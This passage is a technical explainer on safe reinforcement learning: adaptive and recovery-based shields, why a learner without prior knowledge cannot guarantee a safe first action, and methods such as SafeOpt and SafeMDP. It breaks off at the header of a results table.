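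The calculated risks are only as accurate as the models of the other agents' behaviour. The designer can estimate these models by watching the agents on a smaller map, provided that they behave the same way on the large one.

### When the safety rule changes

Sometimes the model of the system is correct but the safety rule changes. The robot in Corsi and colleagues' work detects obstacles only within a small square around it, and its safety rule changes whenever it discovers one.

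On the coarsest grid that Corsi and colleagues used, this region contains 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. Corsi and colleagues instead prepare 400 small shields, one for each cell that could be blocked, and combine the relevant ones when the robot sees which cells are blocked.

The first step in combining them is to keep only the actions that all the relevant shields allow:

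∇(s) = ∇₁(s) ∩ ∇₂(s) ∩ … ∩ ∇ₖ(s).

This can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a robot that cannot stop or reverse reaches a fork with an obstacle in each branch. Each obstacle's shield allows only the other branch, so the intersection of their permitted actions is empty. The second step therefore removes the fork from the set of permitted states, along with any action that could lead there. It repeats this until every remaining state has at least one permitted action.

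The combined shield blocks no more than a shield computed from scratch on the same grid. Each small shield allows everything that is safe for its own obstacle, so their intersection allows any behaviour that is safe for all the obstacles. The second step is also faster than computing a shield from scratch because it can skip every transition that any of the small shields has already excluded.

Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes for the finest, on a personal computer. The researchers then ran 70 random navigation problems on each grid. On average, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Recomputing it from scratch was almost always slower, and the fivefold difference mentioned earlier was on the finest grid.

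Even the faster method may be too slow for the robot in the experiment. Many of the adaptations take longer than one step of the robot's model, which lasts 0.1 seconds. Stopping the robot would not fully solve the problem, because disturbances in the model can still push it by up to 0.01 units per step in each direction. Over three seconds that could add up to 0.3 units, in a region that extends only one unit from the robot on each side. A simulation can pause while the computer works, but a physical robot would need a faster computer or a shield that allowed for the delay.

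Another difficulty with changing shields at every step is that an action the current shield allows might lead to a state where the next shield allows no action. Corsi and colleagues address this by treating everything outside the visible region as an obstacle. Some of these imaginary obstacles disappear as the robot moves, so the actual conditions tend to be better than those assumed. In the experiments, the robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck. All the obstacles were stationary, and Corsi and colleagues leave moving ones to future work.

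### When some of the parameters are unknown

A designer may know the equations that govern a system without knowing all the numbers in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* gives the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. Worn brakes would lower θ, and a steady downhill slope would raise φ.

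If the strongest braking command is −B, the train can count on slowing down at a rate of at least

b = θ_low · B − φ_high,

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. From speed v it needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop. Before the shield allows the train to accelerate, it works out the highest speed and furthest position the train could reach before the next decision, then checks that the train could still stop before e.

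The shield becomes more permissive as the bounds improve. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 and the shield must reserve 500 metres. If measurements later show θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the rate is 0.85 and the reserve shrinks to about 235 metres.

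Before the train runs, the designer uses a theorem prover to prove that the shield is safe for any correct bounds. The designer must also prove that a state classified as safe stays classified as safe when the bounds improve. At run time, the computer only needs to update the bounds and insert them into a formula.

Measurements contain noise, so the bounds can be wrong. When the train is coasting, u is zero and the sensor measures φ plus an error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then after n measurements

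φ_high = (average measurement) + z · σ/√n

is a correct upper bound with probability 1 − ε, where z depends on ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. If σ is 0.1, a single measurement requires a safety margin of 0.56, which is far too wide to be useful for this train. The average of 100 measurements requires only 0.056.

Each update uses part of a failure budget. With a total budget of 10⁻⁶, for example, the shield can make 100 updates at 10⁻⁸ each. Once the budget is gone, the shield stops updating the bounds and keeps protecting the train with the last ones. By the main theorem, the whole run, however long, is safe with a probability of at least one minus the initial budget.

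The theorem would fail if the agent could take many measurements and keep only the favourable ones. The software therefore makes the agent decide how to weight the measurements before it sees their values, and uses each measurement for only one round of updates. The designer must also supply the correct initial bounds, equations and description of the noise.

This shield is dynamic because observations revise it, but it learns only a few numbers within a supplied model. It also relies on θ and φ staying constant throughout a run. The bounds can tighten but never loosen, so if rain makes the track slippery halfway through, the shield keeps using the braking rate it established on dry rails. A new run can start with fresh bounds and a fresh budget, but a change during a run makes the model wrong.

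### What happens when the model is wrong

In the safety game of the previous section, the agent wins if the abstraction fails before the safety rule does. This determines what is left of the guarantee after a model error. In the notation used there, Alshiekh and colleagues define the states that count as safe for the agent as

{ (q, q̂) : q is not the error state, or q̂ is the error state }.

Without the second condition, the environment player could make an impossible move in the first round, such as emptying a full water tank in one second, and the agent could never win.

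The same condition removes all protection afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues merge the states in which the abstraction has failed into one "paradise state", which the game can never leave. From there every action keeps the game in the winning region, so

∇(paradise, l) = A for every label l.

The shield no longer blocks any action. For example, if the water tank's level jumps by five litres in a second, a shield built exactly this way will then let the agent open the valve at level 98.

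An engineer can at least use the event as an alarm, since the game reaches the paradise state only if the abstraction was wrong, but the alarm may come too late. Suppose the tank springs a leak that raises the outflow to 2 litres a second, when the abstraction allows at most 1. While the valve is open and 2 litres a second flow in, the level holds steady, which the abstraction permits, so nobody notices the leak. At level 4 the agent closes the valve, as the shield allows. One second later the level is 2, and the alarm goes off because the level has fallen too fast. The rule against wear requires the valve to stay closed for another two seconds, but the tank will be empty after one, so the agent must either break that rule or let the tank run empty.

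Errors in probabilities are harder to detect. If a designer expects gusts of wind in 5% of steps but they occur in 15%, only a count over many steps can reveal the error, because any single gust is consistent with the model. In the meantime, the shield underestimates every risk that involves wind. Modelling errors can also accumulate over a long run, which *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives as one reason to calculate risks over a short horizon.

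### What to do until the model is updated

The simplest way to detect a mismatch is to predict the next state and compare it with the one that follows:

|s − s_pred| > λ.

In a noisy system, a low threshold λ causes false alarms and a high one lets real changes go unnoticed.

Rebuilding the model takes time, and the agent needs protection until the new one is ready. Some systems have an emergency action that does not depend on the faulty model. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier drone controller that could switch off the rotors and open a parachute. The paper's own method keeps the agent working but makes the shield more cautious by forbidding every state that is closer to a known danger than a set distance, which equals the latest prediction error.

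The test environment was a 10-by-10 grid of ice with 16 holes. At first each action moves the robot by one tile, and a small neural network learns to predict the movement. Then the ice becomes slippery and the robot slides one tile further in the same direction. The prediction is now wrong by one tile, so the shield also forbids tiles next to a hole. This is exactly the margin the robot needs, because it lands one tile past the predicted tile, and that tile cannot be a hole if the predicted tile is not next to one. The computer collects 1,000 new samples, retrains the network, and removes the margin only after 800 correct predictions in a row.

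Averaged over 50 trials, the rate of unsafe states was 0.77% for an agent without a shield, 0.0156% for one with an ordinary shield that also retrained its model, and 0.00179% for one with the extra margin. The rate with the extra margin was almost nine times lower than with the ordinary shield, but it isn't guaranteed. Nothing protects the robot from the first slide, because the method needs that slide to calculate the margin.

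In 60% of the trials, the robot with the extra margin never reached an unsafe state. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the failures in the other trials to inaccurate retraining of the network. The margin also blocked the route the robot had already learned, so the robot took longer to find its way to the goal. The environment had no randomness, so a single wrong prediction was enough to show that something had changed.

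In two of the 50 trials, the robot did not recover when the ice returned to normal. The retrained model was wrong, so the robot kept entering unsafe states. Those failures produced no useful data for correcting the model, so it stayed wrong.

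## Why a learner with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety at the start

A learner with no prior knowledge has no protection against the harm an untried action might cause. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, so without external knowledge it cannot completely avoid such states in a high-risk environment.

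The survey offers this as an observation, without a formal proof. A short argument about two environments supplies one.

### Two environments that look the same

Suppose an agent has two actions, a and b. In environment E₁, a is fatal and b is safe, and in environment E₂ the reverse is true. Both start in the same state and give the agent the same observations, so it cannot tell them apart before its first action.

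The agent may choose at random. Let q be the probability that it picks a. The agent has the same information in both environments, so q is the same in both, and

Pr(failure in E₁) = q, Pr(failure in E₂) = 1 − q.

These add up to one, so the larger of them is at least one half:

max(q, 1 − q) ≥ 1/2.

The agent can do no better than toss a coin to choose its first action, so a designer cannot guarantee with even 51% confidence that it will survive that action in whichever environment it is in.

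Adding a shield does not help if the shield relies on the same observations as the agent. The agent and shield together are then another learner, with its own probability q of choosing a. If the shield blocks a, for example, q is zero and the agent is certain to fail in E₂.

The worst-case probability of failure rises with the number of actions. Suppose only one of k actions is safe. There are then k possible environments, one for each action that could be the safe one. The agent's probabilities of choosing the k actions add up to one, so at least one action has a probability of 1/k or less. In the environment where that action is the safe one, the agent fails with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, or 90% with ten actions.

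Now suppose the agent faces n choices in a row, each between one fatal action and one safe one. Every combination is possible, so there are 2ⁿ environments. Surviving one choice tells the agent nothing about the next. To get through a particular environment, it has to pick exactly that environment's sequence of safe actions. Let p(c) be the probability that the agent picks the sequence c, as long as it stays alive. These probabilities add up to one over 2ⁿ sequences, so for at least one of them

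p(c) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

For n = 10 the bound is 1/1,024, so in at least one environment the agent's chance of survival is under 0.1%.

### No guarantee is different from certain failure

These are all worst-case figures. An agent that always picks b is safe in E₁, and an agent facing a chain of ten choices may happen to choose safely every time. The argument shows that there is some environment in which the agent fails, but not that the agent is in it.

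Many environments are also much less dangerous than these. If one action in a hundred is fatal, an agent that picks at random survives its first action 99% of the time. But a designer can guarantee that 99% only with prior knowledge that the other 99 actions are safe. Without that knowledge, the agent may still survive, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is.

A learned shield can therefore prevent every accident in an experiment without contradicting the argument. That result is evidence about the environments tested, but a guarantee for a learner with no prior knowledge would have to cover every environment that looks the same at the start.

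### How restarts limit the number of failures

The agent can do better if a failure ends only the current attempt and it can start again with its memory intact. If the hazards are also deterministic, an action that is fatal once in a given state is always fatal there, so the agent can record the action and state and never repeat the mistake.

In the chain of n choices, this agent can fail at most once at each choice, because only the safe action is left after a failure. The agent cannot guarantee that it will never fail, but it will fail at most n times in total, however many attempts it makes.

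No other method would do much better, because the first try at each choice is a guess. Averaged over all 2ⁿ environments, half of these guesses are wrong. Any agent that continues until it completes the chain will therefore fail at least n/2 times on average in some environment, which is five times for a chain of ten choices.

When harm arrives late, the agent must fail more times to learn what to avoid. Suppose a corridor leads to a room where all four available actions are fatal. The mistake is entering the room, but the agent has to fail four times, once with each action, before it can conclude this. The agent is carrying out the backward computation of a safety game, but it discovers each losing move by making it.

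Whether a finite number of failures is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Ten crashes might be acceptable while a controller learns to fly a toy drone, but not while it learns to fly an aircraft with passengers.

### Hazards that strike at random

When hazards are deterministic, a single harmless try proves that an action causes no immediate harm in that state. If hazards are random, even many harmless tries are not proof. An action that causes damage in 1% of tries has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 tries.

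*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows what a designer can still guarantee, starting with a system that has one state and K actions, M of them unsafe. Each unsafe action a causes damage with probability μₐ whenever the agent takes it, and the other actions never do. The agent drops an action the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe action and suffers at most M damaging events.

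Castellano and colleagues also count the agent's exposure, which is the number of times it takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. The agent needs 1/μₐ tries on average to see an unsafe action cause damage, so

expected exposure ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M.

Rare hazards add the most to this sum. An action that causes damage half the time adds 2, while one that causes damage once in a thousand tries adds 1,000.

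The number of failures is still limited, but it becomes hard to know when the last one has happened. If the agent chooses evenly among the remaining actions, and every unsafe action causes damage with a probability of at least μ_low, the expected time to find all the unsafe actions is at most

(M + (K − M) · ln(M + 1)) / μ_low.

With ten actions, five of them unsafe, and μ_low = 0.01, this comes to about 1,400 rounds. For 95% confidence, the bound rises to about 5,600. Both figures depend on μ_low, which the designer has to know beforehand. Without that value, an action that has caused no damage in a million tries may still cause damage on the next.

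In many systems no action is perfectly safe, so an agent that dropped each action at the first sign of damage would eventually have none left. The designer then has to set a tolerable rate of damage, μ, and the agent has to collect evidence before it drops anything. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that compares the rate μ with a slightly lower rate, μ − ε. The expected number of tries before the agent drops an unsafe action is at most

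1 + ln(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε),

where α limits the chance of wrongly dropping an action whose rate is μ − ε or lower, and kl measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart. For μ = 0.10, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 146 tries. An action with a damage rate just above 10% could therefore cause around 15 damaging events, on average, before the agent stopped using it.

For a full MDP, Castellano and colleagues have to allow for damage that appears some steps after the action responsible. They call the longest such delay the lag, L. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ρ the smallest transition probability above zero, their method finds every unsafe combination of state and action after an expected number of samples of at most

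(L + 1) · (S·A/ρ) · ln(S·A + 1).

With 100 states, four actions, a lag of three steps and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 96,000 samples. The paper acknowledges that this bound is loose. The bound also assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state on request. This is possible in a simulator, but not for a robot that has to travel from one state to the next. Castellano and colleagues write that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their setting because the method has no model.

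### The assumption that every mistake is recoverable

Many learning algorithms come with proofs that they explore efficiently, but these proofs usually assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe ergodicity informally as the property that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They write that other researchers present it as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to where it started. E₁ and E₂ are not ergodic either, because no policy leads back from a fatal action, so proofs that assume ergodicity do not apply to them.

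An algorithm designed for ergodic environments can be especially dangerous in non-ergodic ones. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus for actions whose effects are not yet well known, which draws the agent towards them.

Instead of making the assumption, Moldovan and Abbeel require a policy to be δ-safe, meaning that the agent could return to its starting state with a probability of at least δ when somebody ends the experiment. They calculate this probability from a prior belief about which environments are likely and require a single return policy that works well enough across all of them.

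The paper explains the second condition with another pair of environments, each with a probability of 0.5. In both, the agent can move from the start S to a state B, but the way back goes through U in one environment and through L in the other. The agent could return from B if it knew which environment it was in. Going to B is unsafe because it does not know this.

Prior knowledge did not eliminate the risk in their main experiment either. They simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Although it started with a height map based on satellite measurements, exploring with a safety level of 100% was impossible.

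At a safety level of 98%, the rover still learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did with ordinary exploration, measured by how much the uncertainty of its map fell. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Lowering the safety level to 70% increased the amount learned almost fivefold.

### An agent that has to try everything

There is one setting in which failure really is close to certain. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that must eventually behave optimally in every environment with computable probabilities, without restarts. Let h be the agent's history up to time t, V*(h) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there, and V^π(h) the value of the agent's own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that

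V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1, in every such environment.

This standard is lenient because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or eventually have no recurring opportunity to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever.

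The proof uses a pair of environments that look the same:

1. Take any course of action, however dangerous, and suppose that the agent tries it only n times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries that course of action once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the extra attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second one, it goes on missing the maximum reward and never becomes optimal, which contradicts the requirement.
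4. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, whenever the opportunity keeps recurring. If a course of action destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

In the earlier example, the agent could not rule out that an untried action was fatal. Here, the agent must keep exploring to be optimal, because an action might turn out to be wonderful. It could stop exploring if it gave up on optimality, so ignorance alone does not make disaster inevitable. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

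### Why occasional help is not enough in general

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the problem of avoiding catastrophe hopeless for an agent that learns by trial and error alone, because an untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster". They then examine how much help an agent needs if it can ask someone what to do.

In this model, the agent receives an input x at each of T steps and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right one. Each choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

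The agent may also apply the mentor's advice for one input to a similar one. If it uses the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L · |x − x′|, for some constant L.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with both kinds of help, the worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. This means there are problems in which the agent is almost certain not to survive, although the mentor is certain to. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

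The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. Each section has one safe action out of two, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. The rule about similar inputs limits the damage from a wrong guess, but the agent makes so many guesses that the small risks accumulate.

For example, take L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, and suppose the agent asks 100 questions. At least 9,900 sections remain without an answer. A wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes roughly 495,000 of them. Its chance of surviving them all is about

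(1 − 0.000025)^495,000 ≈ 0.000004,

or four in a million.

Asking for help is enough when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs with irreversible actions and no restarts, where the regret and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

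### Common replies and the knowledge they require

Several strategies that seem to avoid the problem of the first action depend on information that E₁ and E₂, as described, do not provide.

The simplest precaution is to do nothing until it is clear what is safe. This works only if waiting is safe, as with online shielding when its analysis is late. A learner with no prior knowledge has no way to tell, because waiting is also an action it has not tried. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who practises with a model helicopter, keeping it low enough to land safely if switched off. The pilot can rely on switching it off only because of what they already know about helicopters and the ground. Even when waiting is safe, an agent that only waits never learns the task.

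A stricter shield could block every action that it has no evidence for. At the first step that means every action, so the shield needs at least one that is safe by prior knowledge. It also needs a way to infer from the permitted actions that others are safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves what happens if no such inference is possible. A learner that guarantees safety can never leave the initial set of safe actions. If the best of these falls short of the best safe action overall by c* per round, the learner loses at least

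T · c*

over T rounds. With a shortfall of 0.2 per round, for example, the loss after 1,000 rounds is at least 200, and it keeps growing at the same rate. This learner is safe, but it pays for its safety forever.

A learner can avoid some dangers if it sees warning signs first and knows what they mean. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, the agent sees the heights of all the neighbouring squares before it moves, so it can recognise a cliff that it could not climb back up. It also has to know the rule that connects height with danger. In the two-environment example, a red light would not help if it could mean either "a is fatal" or "b is fatal".

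An agent could try to learn from experience what the signs mean, but García and Fernández note that methods guided by a learned measure of risk fail to detect danger in the early steps, before the measure is accurate. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) avoids this problem by starting from a set of points already known to be safe and extending it cautiously.

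A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities as it learns. Suppose the prior gives E₁ a probability of 0.99 and the agent picks b. Its risk according to the prior is only 1%, but if it is actually in E₂, it is certain to fail. The 1% is an average over environments weighted by the prior, so it is only as reliable as the prior. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, by Plaut and colleagues, adds that the prior has to include the true environment, or a good approximation of it, and that the calculations can become intractable in complex environments.

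A prior does not necessarily make an agent cautious at the start either. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5. A second action either yields nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or yields nothing forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action yielding nothing forever. Under this prior, trying the second action once at the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still receives nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it stops. The agent therefore explores early, when it knows least. If the second action were fatal and the prior had left out that possibility, the agent would learn this only by taking the action.

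Training in a simulator lets an agent fail where failure does no harm. An agent facing the chain of ten choices could fail up to ten times in the simulator and then complete the real chain without failing. This works only if the simulator is right about every choice. If it swaps the safe and fatal actions at one of them, the agent will always take the fatal action there, whereas an agent choosing at random would take it half the time.

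A simulator is a model of the system, so the designer needs information about the system to build one. García and Fernández raise a similar point about transferring what an agent learns from one task to another. They say that the agent cannot always learn the first task safely, and that the two tasks may differ too much for the lessons to carry over. Plaut and colleagues argue that even an agent trained entirely in a controlled laboratory will eventually meet real-world situations that its training did not include, if it is general enough.

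## What prior knowledge is enough for safety from the first step

A safe first step requires much less than a full model. One action known to be safe is enough, but to try others, the agent must be able to tell whether an action is safe before taking it. It can do this if safety changes smoothly from one choice to the next, if some policy can always bring the system back from danger, or if the designer has a model of the agent's own movements.

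### A safe starting point and a limit on how fast safety changes

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) study how to find the best setting x of a device or treatment. After each trial the agent receives a noisy measurement of an unknown function f(x), and every trial must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. One application is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where the physician wants the most helpful pattern but must never apply a painful one.

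Their algorithm, SafeOpt, requires two pieces of prior knowledge. One is a seed set S₀ of settings that the designer knows to be safe. The other is that f is smooth, which includes a limit on how fast it can change, called a Lipschitz constant L:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

If f(x) exceeds the threshold by a margin m, then

f(x′) ≥ h + m − L · |x − x′|,

so every setting within a distance of m/L is safe too.

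For example, suppose an engineer wants to know how fast a pump can run. Let f(x) be the number of bars by which the pressure stays below its limit at speed x, so that h = 0. The true function, which the engineer does not know, is f(x) = 4 − x. The engineer knows only that speed 0 is safe and that the pressure changes by at most 2 bars per unit of speed, so L = 2. If the measurements are exact, the search runs as follows:

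- At speed 0 the margin is 4, which certifies every speed up to 4/2 = 2.
- At speed 2 the margin is 2, which certifies every speed up to 3.
- At speed 3 the margin is 1, which certifies every speed up to 3.5.

Each measurement halves the remaining distance to the true limit of 4. After six measurements, the engineer has certified speeds up to about 3.94 without crossing the limit. A more cautious engineer who assumed L = 4 would have certified speeds only up to about 3.29.

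An engineer who assumed L = 0.5 would use the margin of 4 at speed 0 to certify every speed up to 8, which is twice the true limit, and the second trial could burst a pipe. A wrong seed set is worse, because even the first trial may be unsafe.

The method can also miss good settings. If the pump were unsafe between speeds 4 and 6 but safe and more efficient at 7, the engineer would never find out, because no chain of certified speeds crosses the gap. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best setting that such a chain can reach.

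### Working with noisy measurements

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt needs an estimate of f and of how far that estimate could be wrong. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the values at two points are related. From the measurements so far, the Gaussian process calculates a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, including those that nobody has tried. The interval

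μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

should then contain f(x), where β controls how cautious the interval is.

Let ℓ(x) be the lower end of this interval. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Suppose the Gaussian process estimates the pump's margin at speed 2 to be 2 bars, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If √β = 3, the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.4 bars, which certifies speeds up to 2.7 instead of 3. Further measurements at speed 2 shrink the standard deviation and extend the certified range.

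SafeOpt measures only inside the certified set. It considers settings that might be the best and settings that could enlarge the set if f were at the upper end of its interval. It then picks the one with the widest interval, where a measurement is likely to reveal the most.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds a setting almost as good as the best reachable one. To prove this, Sui and colleagues set

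β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial, B is a limit on the complexity of f, and γ_t measures how much t measurements can reveal about f. These intervals are extremely wide. With γ_t = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 10, the second term alone extends them more than 200 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Such an interval would certify almost nothing until the standard deviation became tiny.

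The designer also has to choose L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for adding this critical parameter, and uses the Gaussian process directly. Sui and colleagues mention a similar variant, which certifies a setting if its own lower bound is above the threshold. Safety then doesn't depend on L, but the kernel still contains an assumption about smoothness. If f is less smooth than the kernel implies, the intervals will be too narrow and the algorithm may certify a dangerous setting.

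### When the agent has to travel

A physician can choose any certified pattern of stimulation at any time, but a robot has to travel to a place before it can take a measurement there, and it may be unable to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* extends SafeOpt to the robot's situation with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, which the designer knows, but the designer does not know which states are safe.

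SafeMDP lets the agent visit a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- The confidence bounds certify that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the states it could already visit safely.
- A path through certified states leads from it back to those earlier states.

Suppose a rover could drop onto a flat ledge whose only exit is a slope that the algorithm has not yet certified. The ledge itself is safe, but the rover must stay off it until measurements from elsewhere show that it can use the slope.

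The guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and it eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The designer must supply a starting set whose states are all safe and connected to one another. A single safe state is enough if the agent has an action that keeps it there.

The experiment used height data from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25 degrees to leave a margin. The area contained a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted an unsafe move.

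SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. When the researchers removed the requirement that the rover have a way back, it soon got stuck. When they removed the safety check instead, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that did not seek out measurements that would enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

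These results do not test the theorem directly, because the experiment used β = 2 throughout instead of the much larger values in the proof. The lower bound was therefore only about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. Under the model, a move whose lower bound just met the threshold would have roughly an 8% chance of violating it. The researchers also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, and on a real mission somebody would have to choose those settings before the rover moved.

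### A policy that can bring the system back

SafeMDP relies on knowing where each action leads. For some systems, the designer knows which states are dangerous but not exactly how the system responds to each action. In that case, a backup policy known to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety can take over when the shield rejects the agent's action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer has a backup policy and an invariant set. When the system is in the set, the backup policy can keep it there whatever disturbances occur. The agent may leave the set to pursue reward, as long as the backup policy could bring it back.

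#### Where the backup comes from

In the experiments, the backup is a simple linear controller,

u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq),

where x_eq is a resting state, u_eq is the control input that holds the system there, and K determines how strongly the controller corrects each deviation. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, the resting state is a motionless cart with an upright pole. The researchers calculate K with a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, which uses a linear approximation of the system near the resting state. For most of the tasks, they then use a software toolbox or a direct argument to determine the invariant set.

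The paper describes the system's dynamics as unknown, but these calculations use the equations of the simulated environment. The agent can learn without the equations, but designing the backup requires some knowledge of how the system behaves near its resting state. An engineer might instead have an old controller with a long record of safe operation, although that record would not prove that a particular set is invariant.

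#### When the backup takes over

The shield learns to predict the system with Gaussian processes, which it fits to the agent's experience. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts what will happen if the agent's proposed action is followed by the backup policy for up to N steps.
2. For each predicted step it calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
3. It lets the agent's action through if every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

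Suppose the pole must stay within 0.2095 radians of vertical, or about 12 degrees, and the predicted angle at some step is 0.15. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a region that extends 3.82 standard deviations reaches 0.188 and passes the check. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.226, so the backup takes over. As the agent gathers data, the predictions become more certain and the shield allows more actions.

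The regions come from a formula, which saves a great deal of simulation. To confirm with 99% confidence that the risk at one step is at most 10⁻⁴, the computer would otherwise need about 46,000 successful random simulations in a row for every decision.

#### What the shield guarantees

Let ε_t be the risk that the shield tolerates at step t. If the system starts in the invariant set and the predictions are correct, then

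Pr(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T).

The proof shows that the system can always return. If an action passes the check, the backup policy can then bring the system back with a probability of at least 1 − ε_t. If an action fails, the backup policy carries out the return that the previous check established. With a tolerance ε_t of 10⁻⁴ per step, the guaranteed probability is about 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. For a run with no fixed end, the tolerances have to shrink so that their sum stays below the total limit.

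All of this depends on the learned model. Under a second theorem, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the Gaussian processes estimate their own errors correctly and the predicted states are close enough to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the second condition with 5,000 samples per step. The results for the pole and the simplest driving task mostly supported it. In the obstacle tasks, the predicted states failed a test for asymmetry at every step from 12 to 20, although with so many samples the test can detect even small deviations.

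The regions are also too small for the step in the proof that treats each one as containing 99.99% of the possible states. Each region is an ellipsoid extending 3.82 standard deviations from the mean, which in four dimensions contains only about 99.4% of a normal distribution. A check against a single limit, such as the largest angle to one side, is unaffected, because a normally distributed quantity has a more than 99.99% chance of staying below a limit 3.82 standard deviations above its mean.

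#### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 1.000 on every task. The table compares the shield on five of the tasks with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that try to keep violations low on average and have no backup policy. Each cell gives the average return, with the probability of safety in brackets.

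| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
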